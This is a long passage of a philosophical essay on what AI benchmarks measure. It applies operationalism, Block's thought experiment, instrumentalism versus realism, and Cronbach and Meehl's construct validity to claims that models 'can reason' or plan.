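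Hempel would have looked for a theory that connects the procedures before accepting twelve concepts, and the beginning of such a theory exists. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

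If this explanation is right, both harnesses measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, one with a poor memory and the other with a good one, so they don't define unrelated concepts that happen to share a name. The explanation also predicts, for instance, that the gap should be small in games so short that a player has little to remember. Bridgman's rule is useful as a warning against assuming that two procedures measure the same thing, but it gives us no reason to stop looking for what connects them.

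### Block's machine

Turing's game raises a different difficulty, because a machine could in principle pass it with nothing but stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. Each time the interrogator types something during the hour, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought this machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, even though its replies would be as sensible as a person's.

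Nobody could build it. Suppose that an hour's conversation runs to 5,000 characters and that only once in every ten characters are there two sensible ways to go on. That already gives 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew that the machine was physically impossible, but it is a fair counterexample to a definition. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to pass", the machine would be intelligent, and opening it up to find a list would make no difference. Most people think the list makes all the difference, so they must mean something more by the word. (Block himself concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior, which is a further and more contentious claim.)

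Even if the example shows that intelligence doesn't consist in passing the test, passing still seems to be good evidence of intelligence when the test is a long, open conversation. No real machine could store the list, so a real machine that passes must be doing something else. This argument fails for a fixed benchmark, because the answers to 500 planning problems would fit in a small file. A pass is therefore stronger evidence against stored answers when the testers could have asked many different questions and kept them secret.

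### When a benchmark becomes the meaning of a word

Boring and Bridgman proposed their definitions openly, but a test can also come to define a word without anyone proposing it. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that this happens with AI capabilities. Researchers start with a capability in mind and build a benchmark that captures part of it. They assume that a good score justifies attributing the whole capability to a system, which Kalaitzidis calls the transferability assumption. Because higher scores count as progress, developers train systems to do well on the benchmark. These systems are good at what the benchmark measures, and they become the standard examples of the capability. Eventually researchers take the capability to be what the benchmark measures.

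Kalaitzidis calls this the circularity problem and distinguishes it from two more familiar problems, contamination and Goodhart's law. The invented benchmark helps illustrate the differences.

A system might get 412 planning problems right because they were in its training data. This contamination doesn't change what people mean by "planning", and testing the system on new problems will reveal it.

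Goodhart's law is the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. In AI, it applies when developers optimize a score that used to track something they wanted. A company could train its system on a hundred thousand written planning problems, none of them from the benchmark. The system's score would rise, even on fresh written problems, while its delivery schedules stayed as bad as before. Here too, "planning" keeps its meaning, which includes running a depot, so anyone who visits the depot can see that the score no longer tracks planning ability.

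With circularity, the meaning of the capability term changes as well. Suppose that after some years of such training, engineers, customers and textbook writers all use "planning" to mean solving written problems with stated constraints. Noticing a constraint that nobody has mentioned, such as a street too narrow for the van, no longer counts as part of planning. The system still fails at the depot, but people attribute this to something else, perhaps a lack of local knowledge. The score now matches the capability because "planning" has come to mean only what the test measures. The premise that "planner" means "system that passes B" would then be true, although nobody had chosen that definition.

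Kalaitzidis offers little evidence about how often this happens, since his paper examines a single research proposal. Showing it would require tracing how researchers used a word before and after a benchmark became popular. Also, not every change of meaning is a corruption. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, partly because the use of words would have changed. If usage changes because machines turn out to do much of what people valued in thinking, that is an ordinary case of learning. Kalaitzidis's complaint applies only where a concept has lost something people cared about without their noticing.

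### The four-step audit

Kalaitzidis proposes a procedure for catching the problem before anyone builds the benchmark. An auditor first states the capability that developers claim, then identifies the theoretical assumptions behind the claim, and then works out what those assumptions require of a system and its surroundings. Finally, the auditor asks whether the proposed test can distinguish a system that has the required mechanism from one that gets the same results in a simpler way.

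Kalaitzidis applies it to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems capable of "autonomous learning", which means learning from the world without people managing the training. The proposal draws partly on cybernetics, whose founder, Norbert Wiener, treated learning as the correction of errors through feedback from the environment. Kalaitzidis infers that an autonomous learner must adjust to such feedback in real time. But Dupoux and his colleagues suggest testing how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis argues that a system could do well on either test because of what it had already learned, without any such feedback. He proposes that testers cut off the feedback and see whether learning suffers.

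That suggestion is good and easy to adapt to the planning benchmark. If planning involves responding to events, testers could have a van break down halfway through the day and tell the system about it in only half of the trials. If the system does equally well whether or not it is told, it isn't using the news.

Still, the audit's last step sets a very demanding standard, because a benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism can satisfy it. If "can" covers anything logically possible, every behavioral test fails, since some version of Block's machine could store the right responses to any finite series of tests, including those with the feedback cut. The standard is usable only if it is limited to rival systems that someone could actually build.

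Kalaitzidis says his approach should be rejected if its criteria fail to separate systems that have the mechanism from those that imitate the results, or if they discriminate no better than standard benchmarks. In particular, it would be refuted if standard benchmarks predicted relevant behavior in "genuinely novel conditions" at least as well as the criteria from his audit. For planners, one could give 30 systems the 500 written problems and the breakdown test, then let each run several depots of a type it had not met before. If the written scores predicted success at the depots as well as the breakdown test did, the audit would have added nothing. His paper reports no such comparison, so the audit is so far a proposal with a clear condition for failure but no results. Testing it would also require deciding which depots count as novel before the results come in.

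He also expects independent auditors to arrive at similar requirements for the same capability, but says that if they don't, the disagreement is "itself a finding rather than a defect". It is hard to see what result would then count against this expectation. A simple fix would be to state in advance how much disagreement would be too much.

### New benchmarks and "genuine" capability

New benchmarks often fail to confirm the results of old ones, so evaluation seems less circular than Kalaitzidis suggests. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's results, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness caused some of that failure, but the new benchmark also exposed a problem that the old ones had not, which was a reason to stop equating abstract reasoning with the earlier puzzles. Its designers evidently had an idea of what they wanted to measure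 that went beyond their existing tests.

Benchmark results can also contradict their builders' expectations. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hypothesized that the number of actions needed would still separate people from AI, and that even an AI that solved a game might have to explore much more than a person would. But Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize published this result and acknowledged that it had expected otherwise.

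Kalaitzidis could answer that successive benchmarks share their blind spots. All three ARC tests use puzzles with definite solutions, and ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3's closed, deterministic games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. He maintains that benchmarks in general turn open-ended abilities into well-defined tasks, so systems that only approximate an ability look the same as those that have it. This worry is reasonable for any particular series of tests but too strong as a claim about all benchmarks. He doesn't quite hold to the stronger claim himself, since he recommends open-world video games as a setting for better benchmarks.

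A critic who responds to every success by saying that the system lacks the genuine ability is making a claim as unfalsifiable as "whatever passes B is a planner". Kalaitzidis avoids this where he names a mechanism and an experiment that would reveal it. He comes close to it when he writes that the traditions behind "autonomous learning", taken seriously, undermine the idea of a single autonomous agent. On that view, no individual system could have the capability, whatever it did, and building one to test would be pointless.

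Some skeptical claims are easier to test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. When ARC Prize reported that Astra was writing compact symbolic descriptions of the games it played, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted this as a real achievement. He said the key open question was how robust the ability is, and suspected that there would be "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". A year of reliable work on such tasks would count against his prediction, although he would need to specify the tasks and how many problems would count as "loads".

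## Instrumentalism and realism about capabilities

Two engineers could agree on every answer a model has given and will ever give, yet one could say that it reasons and the other that it only appears to. Whether they disagree about anything depends on what "this model can reason" means. The claim might be a tool for predicting what the model will do, or it might describe something inside the model that produces its answers. Evidence against the claim on one reading may not count against it on the other.

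### Terms as tools for prediction

Instrumentalism is the view that theories and their terms are tools for prediction, not descriptions of a hidden reality. For an instrumentalist, saying that a model "can reason" lets us draw conclusions, for example from its results on logic problems to its likely results on contract law, and nothing inside the model has to correspond to the word "reason". Popper, who opposed the view, explained it with the words "broken" and "breakable". "This leg is broken" reports a fact, but for an instrumentalist, calling something breakable only permits the inference that it will break if hit hard enough.

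Instrumentalism differs from an operational definition, under which only the score matters. An instrumentalist expects a capability term to be useful beyond the test and would drop it if predictions based on it failed, even if the scores stayed the same.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) gave one of the classic statements of instrumentalism. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he held that the sole purpose of a physical theory is to represent and classify experimental laws, and that the only way to judge a theory is to compare its consequences with those laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he feared that explaining the laws by the real nature of matter would make physical theory depend on metaphysics and draw physicists into the metaphysicians' quarrels. He complained that English physicists used "to represent" and "to explain" to mean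 the same thing.

Instrumentalism and realism are also easy to confuse when interpreting benchmark scores. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) extracts a few underlying factors from many models' scores on a public leaderboard. In places it describes capabilities as "causing" the scores, but it acknowledges that the statistical model is purely observational. Duhem could have accepted the factors as a classification while rejecting the causal claim.

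Duhem may not have been a thorough instrumentalist. He thought physics was moving toward a "natural classification", an ideal ordering of laws that would match the nature of things, so some commentators count him as a kind of realist. A benchmark builder is in a similar position if they call "reasoning" a convenient grouping of tests but expect better tests to converge on the same grouping. There seems to be little reason to expect this convergence unless the grouping matches something in the models.

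Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in 1980, differs from instrumentalism by reading theories literally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) explains. A theory of electrons is true only if there are electrons. But to accept the theory, a scientist need only believe that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that what it implies about observable things is true. On this view, "this model can reason" may well be a claim about a hidden process, but an engineer can rely on it without taking a position on whether that process exists. The engineer could still be wrong, because empirical adequacy covers everything observable that ever happens. If the model answered well for a year and then failed on the next year's problems, that failure would refute the engineer's belief that the claim is empirically adequate.

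### Can an instrument be refuted?

Popper objected that instrumentalism leaves no room for refutation. A scientist tests a theory by looking for cases in which it should fail if it is false. Engineers test airframes to destruction to learn what load they can bear, and don't reject an airframe because it broke. Similarly, an astronomer who thinks Newton's mechanics is false still uses it where it works. The physicist Werner Heisenberg proposed calling classical mechanics exactly right wherever its concepts apply, instead of calling it false. Popper answered that "right" here means "applicable", so Heisenberg had said only that classical mechanics is applicable where it is applicable.

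A defender of "can reason" can do the same. If a model solves olympiad problems but cannot produce a sensible seating plan for a wedding, the defender can say that the category is useful for mathematics and was never meant to cover seating plans. If the defender narrows the category's scope after every such failure, no failure can count against its usefulness.

Popper himself supplied a good reply to this objection. He wrote that finding an instrument to have a narrower range than expected refutes the theory that it worked over the wider range. A claim about where a tool works is thus an ordinary empirical claim. For example, many possible results would falsify the claim that "Models that get 80% of these logic problems right will get at least 70% of contract-law questions right." The instrumentalist's category can therefore be refuted if its range is fixed in advance rather than drawn afterward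 to fit the successes. Popper's objection still has some force, because an instrumentalist has little reason to test a category where nobody plans to use it.

Tools can also fail by comparison. For an instrumentalist, "can reason" is a bad category if it predicts no better than the raw scores or a rival category. This standard is harsher than it looks. Imagine 200 models that all earn the label "reasoner" by solving at least 400 of 500 logic problems. Half of them scored between 400 and 449, and 50% of these go on to pass a test in contract law. The other half scored 450 or more, and 90% of these pass. Someone who knows only the label should give each model a 70% chance. We can grade the forecasts by their average squared error, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that lower is better:

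Label only: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

Raw score: (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.17

With enough data, a category that consists of one test and a cut-off can't predict better than the test's raw score, because the label is computed from the score and contains no information that the score lacks. To be worth having, a category must draw on other evidence or save people work, for instance by helping a law firm decide which three of a model's forty scores to look at.

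### Summaries and hidden causes

Even if a category predicts well, why it does so remains an open question. *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (MacCorquodale and Meehl, 1948) separates terms that summarize data from terms that posit something behind the data. "Electrical resistance" is a term of the first kind, because to state a wire's resistance is to state what current a given voltage will produce. "Electron" is a term of the second kind. Physicists infer electrons from their measurements, and statements about electrons mean more than any set of measurements does. If the measured relations hold, the statement about resistance is true, but the statement about electrons could still be false. Similarly, one can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant from the assumption that gases consist of small colliding particles, but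 one cannot derive the existence of the particles from the law.

The same term can both summarize measurements and refer to an underlying state. The learning theorist Clark Hull defined "habit strength" by a formula with four measurable quantities, including the number of rewards and the delay before each. MacCorquodale and Meehl argue that if the term means only the formula, habit strength "exists" in the trivial sense that the formula fits. But if it also means a state of the nervous system, "the theory could be false even if the empirical relations hold".

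"Can reason" can be a summary of test results or a claim about their cause. As a summary, it might mean that a model does well on syllogisms, number sequences and proofs, and that models good at one of these tend to be good at the others. Test results alone can refute that. As a claim about the cause, it means that some process in the model works through the steps of a problem and thereby produces the results. This claim could be false even if every score came out as predicted. A developer who establishes the summary and then advertises the process has made a new claim without adding any evidence.

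We can tell whether people treat a capability as a summary of test scores or as their cause by asking what happens to the capability when a score rises. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) contrasts socioeconomic status with dominance. A higher salary raises a person's status, because status summarizes income, education and neighborhood. Psychologists treat dominance as a cause, so they think people agree with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. If reasoning ability is just the average of ten test scores, drilling a model until it scores higher on one test improves its reasoning by definition. Anyone who objects that the drilling might raise the average without improving the reasoning is treating reasoning as a cause.

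### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief combines elements of instrumentalism and realism. One could predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its design, but it is usually easier to treat it as a rational player, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. For example, one might predict that it won't take a knight because it knows it would then lose a rook that it wants to keep. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behavior. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends this to any system that fits, "whatever its innards".

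An obvious worry about Dennett's intentional stance is that it can be applied to anything. In his example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He rules this out because we already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. People sometimes explain language models' behavior in the same way. If a model gets a proof wrong and someone says it reasoned perfectly from a misreading of the question, that explanation is useful only if it helps predict the next misreading.

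A better use of the stance is to find questions where it and a rival strategy lead us to predict different answers. Suppose we tell a model to assume that all whales are fish and that all fish have scales, then ask whether, on those assumptions, whales have scales. We predict "yes" if we treat the model as a reasoner and "no" if we treat it as a device that repeats the usual answer. If the first strategy predicts the model's answers better across thousands of unfamiliar premises and many subjects, then by Dennett's standard the model can reason, and there is no further question of whether it really does.

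Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective fact. Although his test looks only at behavior, a simple mechanism is unlikely to pass a demanding version of it. A thermostat has so few connections to the world that the same device could control the water level in a tank. As engineers give it more ways to sense and act, its internal organization has to become more complicated and fits fewer other jobs.

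The test is harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach to beliefs, on which an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but is not necessary. It points out that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, a model that gets syllogisms wrong while playing a confused student may be reasoning quite well about how such a student would answer. Predictions from the intentional stance must therefore account for the prompt.

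### Borsboom's causal account

A realist about capabilities holds that a capability is something in the system that causes its test results. The clearest version comes from psychology. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A benchmark could then predict a model's performance superbly and still not measure reasoning. (Kalaitzidis's demand for a mechanism is realist in much the same way.)

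The 2003 paper's argument for realism starts from the possibility of error. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, we may wrongly conclude that he is more intelligent. But we can be wrong about their order only if they have a true order. An instrumentalist can explain some errors without a hidden attribute. For example, someone who ranks one model above another on 500 items may be wrong about which has the higher generalized accuracy. But people also often say that a model with lower generalized accuracy reasons better, because the more accurate model relies on shortcuts. This claim makes sense only if reasoning is something apart from the scores.

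Showing that the cause exists is difficult, because good statistical fit is not enough. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that if people toss a set of coins and we record the tosses as answers to test items, the results perfectly fit a standard model of a single underlying ability. Correlations also can't settle what form an ability takes. The five continuous factors of a well-known personality theory would produce the same correlations as six distinct personality types. For the same mathematical reason, we can't tell from correlations among benchmark scores whether models differ in degree in how well they reason or fall into separate kinds, as a label like "reasoner" suggests.

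Borsboom and colleagues also caution that a factor accounting for differences between individuals needn't describe any process within one of them, a point realists often neglect. If 300 models differ along one dimension, that alone doesn't show what produced a particular model's answer to a particular question.

For the realist, "can reason" is true only if some internal state causes the scores. This condition is far too easy to meet, because a model's weights, the numbers set in training, help cause everything it outputs. The realist has to mean a state or process that the various reasoning tasks share. Even then, the claim is only that such a state or process exists, and unsuccessful searches can't refute that. A more specific claim could be refuted, for instance that a certain component is active during syllogisms, proofs and scheduling, and that suppressing it lowers performance on all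 three while leaving spelling and the recall of facts largely intact. This claim would be false if suppressing the component lowered performance on syllogisms but not on proofs.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a model's internal computations produce its behavior, can run experiments like this. In probing, for example, they train a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes attempts to find a model's "beliefs" in this way and to detect lies by comparing those beliefs with the model's outputs. It also says that whether even frontier models have beliefs is highly controversial. A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information but not that the model uses it, so it is weak evidence that the information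 causes the model's behavior.

Changing the activations is a better test. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate step, from Dallas to Texas, helped cause the original answer. It counts against the idea that the model merely stored "Austin" as the reply to that question.

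However, this is a small piece of reasoning, and the state the researchers swapped represents Texas. To support the claim "this model can reason", they would need to find something that plays a similar role across many subjects and kinds of inference. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, reaches a similar verdict on the field as a whole. The mechanisms researchers have identified mostly concern narrow matters, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He finds this unconvincing as support for realism until someone shows a robust link between internal structures and a complex capability such as reasoning. That seems right, but it is a reason to suspend judgment about the cause rather than deny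 that it exists, since tools that explain a quarter of simple prompts could easily miss it.

Freiesleben also doubts that anyone knows what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as reasoners do. A realist can answer by naming the intervention and the result, as in the example of the suppressed component. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop ascribing capabilities to models until somebody finds the causes, because people find the language of capabilities useful for describing and predicting what models do. This defense is close to an instrumentalist's. His own proposal defines a capability by its relations to other capabilities.

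### Can a correct answer show intelligence?

Because behavior underdetermines its causes, some skeptics conclude that no test result could ever show general intelligence. The computer scientist Herbert Roitblat makes the case in detail. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that anyone who infers intelligence from success commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent:

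If the system has general intelligence, it will answer correctly.
It answers correctly.
Therefore it has general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, since something else might have produced the answers. Roitblat compares the inference to working out who took some cookies from the fact that they are missing. For the early ARC-AGI grid puzzles, he suggests that human workers could label every likely grid pattern with its transformation and a program could look up the answers. The workers would then have done all the abstraction.

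Roitblat is right that this inference affirms the consequent, which is logically invalid, but if that were a sufficient objection, nobody could ever infer a cause from an effect. MacCorquodale and Meehl observed that all scientific hypothesizing has this form. Physicists used it when they inferred gas particles from the behavior of gases, and a teacher uses it when inferring from an exam that a student understands algebra. Skeptics also use it when they reason that a mere pattern-matcher would make a certain silly mistake, that the model made it, and that the model is therefore a mere pattern-matcher.

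What matters is how likely the effect would be under each of the possible causes. Let G be the hypothesis that a system uses a general method and N the hypothesis that it uses a narrow one. By Bayes' theorem,

P(G | pass) / P(N | pass) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(pass | G) / P(pass | N)].

Suppose we initially think a system is nine times as likely to use a narrow method as a general one. It then passes an old public benchmark that 90% of general methods and 45% of narrow ones would pass. The odds of a general method double, and its probability rises from 10% to about 18%. If the system had instead passed a set of fresh, varied problems that 90% of general methods but only 3% of narrow ones would pass, the odds would have risen thirtyfold and the probability to about 77%. Neither result is proof, but the second is much stronger evidence of a general method.

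Roitblat's alternative explanation for success on ARC is another list of stored answers, so solving puzzles outside the list can count against it. He eventually grants that scientists could design experiments to test whether a competence is general, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that success gives no evidence about its cause.

He also predicted that the generative models of his time, though able to report known solutions to problems that require insight, would not solve such problems where no answer was known. Later models have done research of that kind. GPT-6 Astra, for example, helped improve the bound on gaps between prime numbers. It could not have copied the result, because no one had found it before, but the method it used may still be narrow. Chess programs found moves that no human had taught them, using a method that works for little besides games.

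### Which view risks more

A well-specified realist claim about a capability rules out more results than an instrumentalist one, so it can be falsified in more ways. If a shared internal process causes a model's success at syllogisms and proofs, its scores should be related in certain ways, and scores that break those relations are evidence against such a process. Experiments on the model's activations could also provide evidence against it, even if a summary of the scores remained accurate. But most realist claims about AI are not well specified. For example, "something in there is reasoning" rules out less than the instrumentalist's modest claim about contract law.

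Researchers might one day find a process that causes success on every kind of reasoning task but is so sensitive to wording that knowing about it doesn't help anyone predict the next answer. A realist would then keep "can reason" as a category, while an instrumentalist would drop it and go back to the raw scores. At present, "can reason" is more likely to fail the instrumentalist's test than the realist's, simply because people can already run the instrumentalist's test, whereas researchers have traced causes for single facts and sums but not for reasoning in general.

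## Giving a category predictions that can fail

Defining a category by a single test yields no predictions, so someone has to supply them. Psychologists took on this task in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. A test that has job applicants manipulate blocks is easy to check, because the employer only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. A test of anxiety is harder to check, because nobody has an undisputed measure of anxiety to compare it with. For such cases the committee introduced the term construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute, or construct, that its builders say it measures.

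### A construct and its network

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who both sat on the committee, explained the new term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation, and 0 is none.) If X's author claims only that X predicts sweaty palms, this correlation is enough evidence. If the author claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has a rival explanation, since X might measure academic ambition and ambitious students also sweat over exams.

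Cronbach and Meehl then added more imaginary results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates with social class or career aims, although it should if it measured ambition. Together, these results make it much more plausible that X measures anxiety than that it measures ambition, though no single result could do this alone.

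The reasoning depends on a set of expectations about anxious people, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network (from the Greek for "law"). The network consists of laws, often only statistical ones, that connect observable things with each other, a construct with something observable, or one construct with another. For planning ability, an example of each might be that systems with high scores on the written benchmark miss fewer deliveries, that planning ability raises benchmark scores, and that planning ability increases with working memory. A construct is scientifically admissible only if some of the laws in its network involve observable things. It gets its meaning from its place in the network, and people learn more about it by adding laws or making the existing ones more exact.

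A vague term can still be open to refutation. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks were crude, and that nobody would know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws involving it. They also expected tough-minded colleagues to fear that construct validity would let in claims that no evidence could confirm. They answered that a claim about a construct must lead to observations by explicit, public steps, and that nobody can maintain it "in the face of recurrent negative results". An investigator whose prediction fails may change the network instead of giving up the test. But this redefines the construct, and the new version needs fresh data, because otherwise anyone could redraw a network to fit the results they already had.

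People who attach different predictions to the same word can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Some disputes about whether models reason probably arise this way. One researcher may expect a model that reasons to cope with unfamiliar wording, while another doesn't. If a model then fails when someone rewords a problem, only the first researcher will treat the failure as evidence against the claim that it reasons.

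People can also come to trust a test more than the standard its builders first checked it against. People originally judged heat by touch, and the thermometer gained credibility because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent, since different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on the scale. People now trust the thermometer over touch. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same pattern in the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgments and later trusted over those judgments.

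People could come to trust a planning benchmark over the dispatchers whose opinions first supported it, and this would not be circular. They came to trust thermometers over their own sense of hot and cold in a similar way, because the readings fit better with everything else they could measure. Kalaitzidis worries about a different case, in which a benchmark takes over the meaning of a word because everybody optimizes for it.

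### Tests that should agree and tests that should not

Cronbach and Meehl left open which correlations an investigator should check first. Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a minimum. Tests of the same trait should agree even when they use very different methods (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). The second requirement was less familiar, because psychologists usually rejected a test for correlating too weakly with something. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a test can also fail by correlating too strongly. Anyone who proposes a new trait assumes that it differs from existing ones, and that assumption can turn out to be false.

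A classic case is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states. Their average correlation with one another was 0.28. Their average correlation with parts of a general mental alertness test was 0.33 when the kind of task differed and 0.42 when it was the same. If social intelligence were a separate ability, its parts should have correlated more strongly with one another than with parts of a test of something else.

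Measuring two traits with the same method can itself make the scores correlate. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how children rate each other more than they reflected courtesy.

To separate traits from methods, Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. Suppose researchers test AI systems on planning and trivia recall, each in a multiple-choice and a written-answer version. Campbell and Fiske would look for the following:

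- The two versions of the planning test correlate well above zero.
- They correlate more strongly than a planning test in one format does with a trivia test in the other.
- They also correlate more strongly than a planning test and a trivia test in the same format.
- If the researchers add further abilities, the correlations among the abilities show the same pattern in every format.

Campbell and Fiske presented this as a departure from Bridgman, for whom two procedures meant two concepts. They kept his demand for definite procedures but wanted several for each concept, as different from one another as possible. The procedures had to agree only to some extent, not give identical results. They argued that an investigator with a single procedure cannot tell how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the method.

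Agreement between two clearly distinct methods is a satisfactory minimum for showing convergence, but discrimination is never complete, because a trait that differs from two others may still coincide with one that nobody has tested. For example, a benchmark builder can show that planning scores differ from trivia scores, but not that they differ from everything else. Popper found a similar asymmetry between refuting a universal statement and proving it.

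### Convergence and discrimination among AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues applied an adapted version of these checks to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, dropped eight with saturated or unreliable scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models.

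The capability benchmarks converged but mostly did not discriminate. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues also predicted whether a model would get an item right, using either one ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measured different things, separate abilities should have helped more with the mixed pairs.

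Desai and colleagues also found method effects. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match with a free response, or grading by another model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Some benchmarks also seemed mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model may say John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks.

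These findings show that categories like "reasoning" and "bias" can fail a test, but not that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general model ability. If stronger models do better at almost everything, scores on any two capability benchmarks will rise together even if the capabilities are distinct. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children because both increase with age. The study does undermine the practice of quoting a high reasoning score and a high knowledge score as independent evidence of a model's quality.

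Some categories did measure something distinct. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the item predictions by 0.062. Over-refusal benchmarks were designed to measure something that refusal benchmarks missed, and the prediction implied by that aim held up.

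### How often benchmark builders offer evidence

Few builders run such checks on their own benchmarks. The review by Bean and colleagues gives the best picture of current practice. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out those that clearly didn't qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept 445 and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

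Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. This figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, as a convergent test requires, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Few papers used statistical tests, so readers often cannot tell whether a reported difference between models is more than chance.

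The percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers averaged only 0.524, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the review and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack construct validity, or evidence for it. That goes further than the review allows. A benchmark that nobody has validated may still measure what its builders intended, and a critic who calls it invalid needs a failed prediction as much as its builders need a successful one. For practical use, though, the burden of proof falls on the test, where Cronbach and Meehl placed it, so a delivery firm would be right to ignore the label "planner" until someone had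 produced evidence for it.

### From a score to a conclusion

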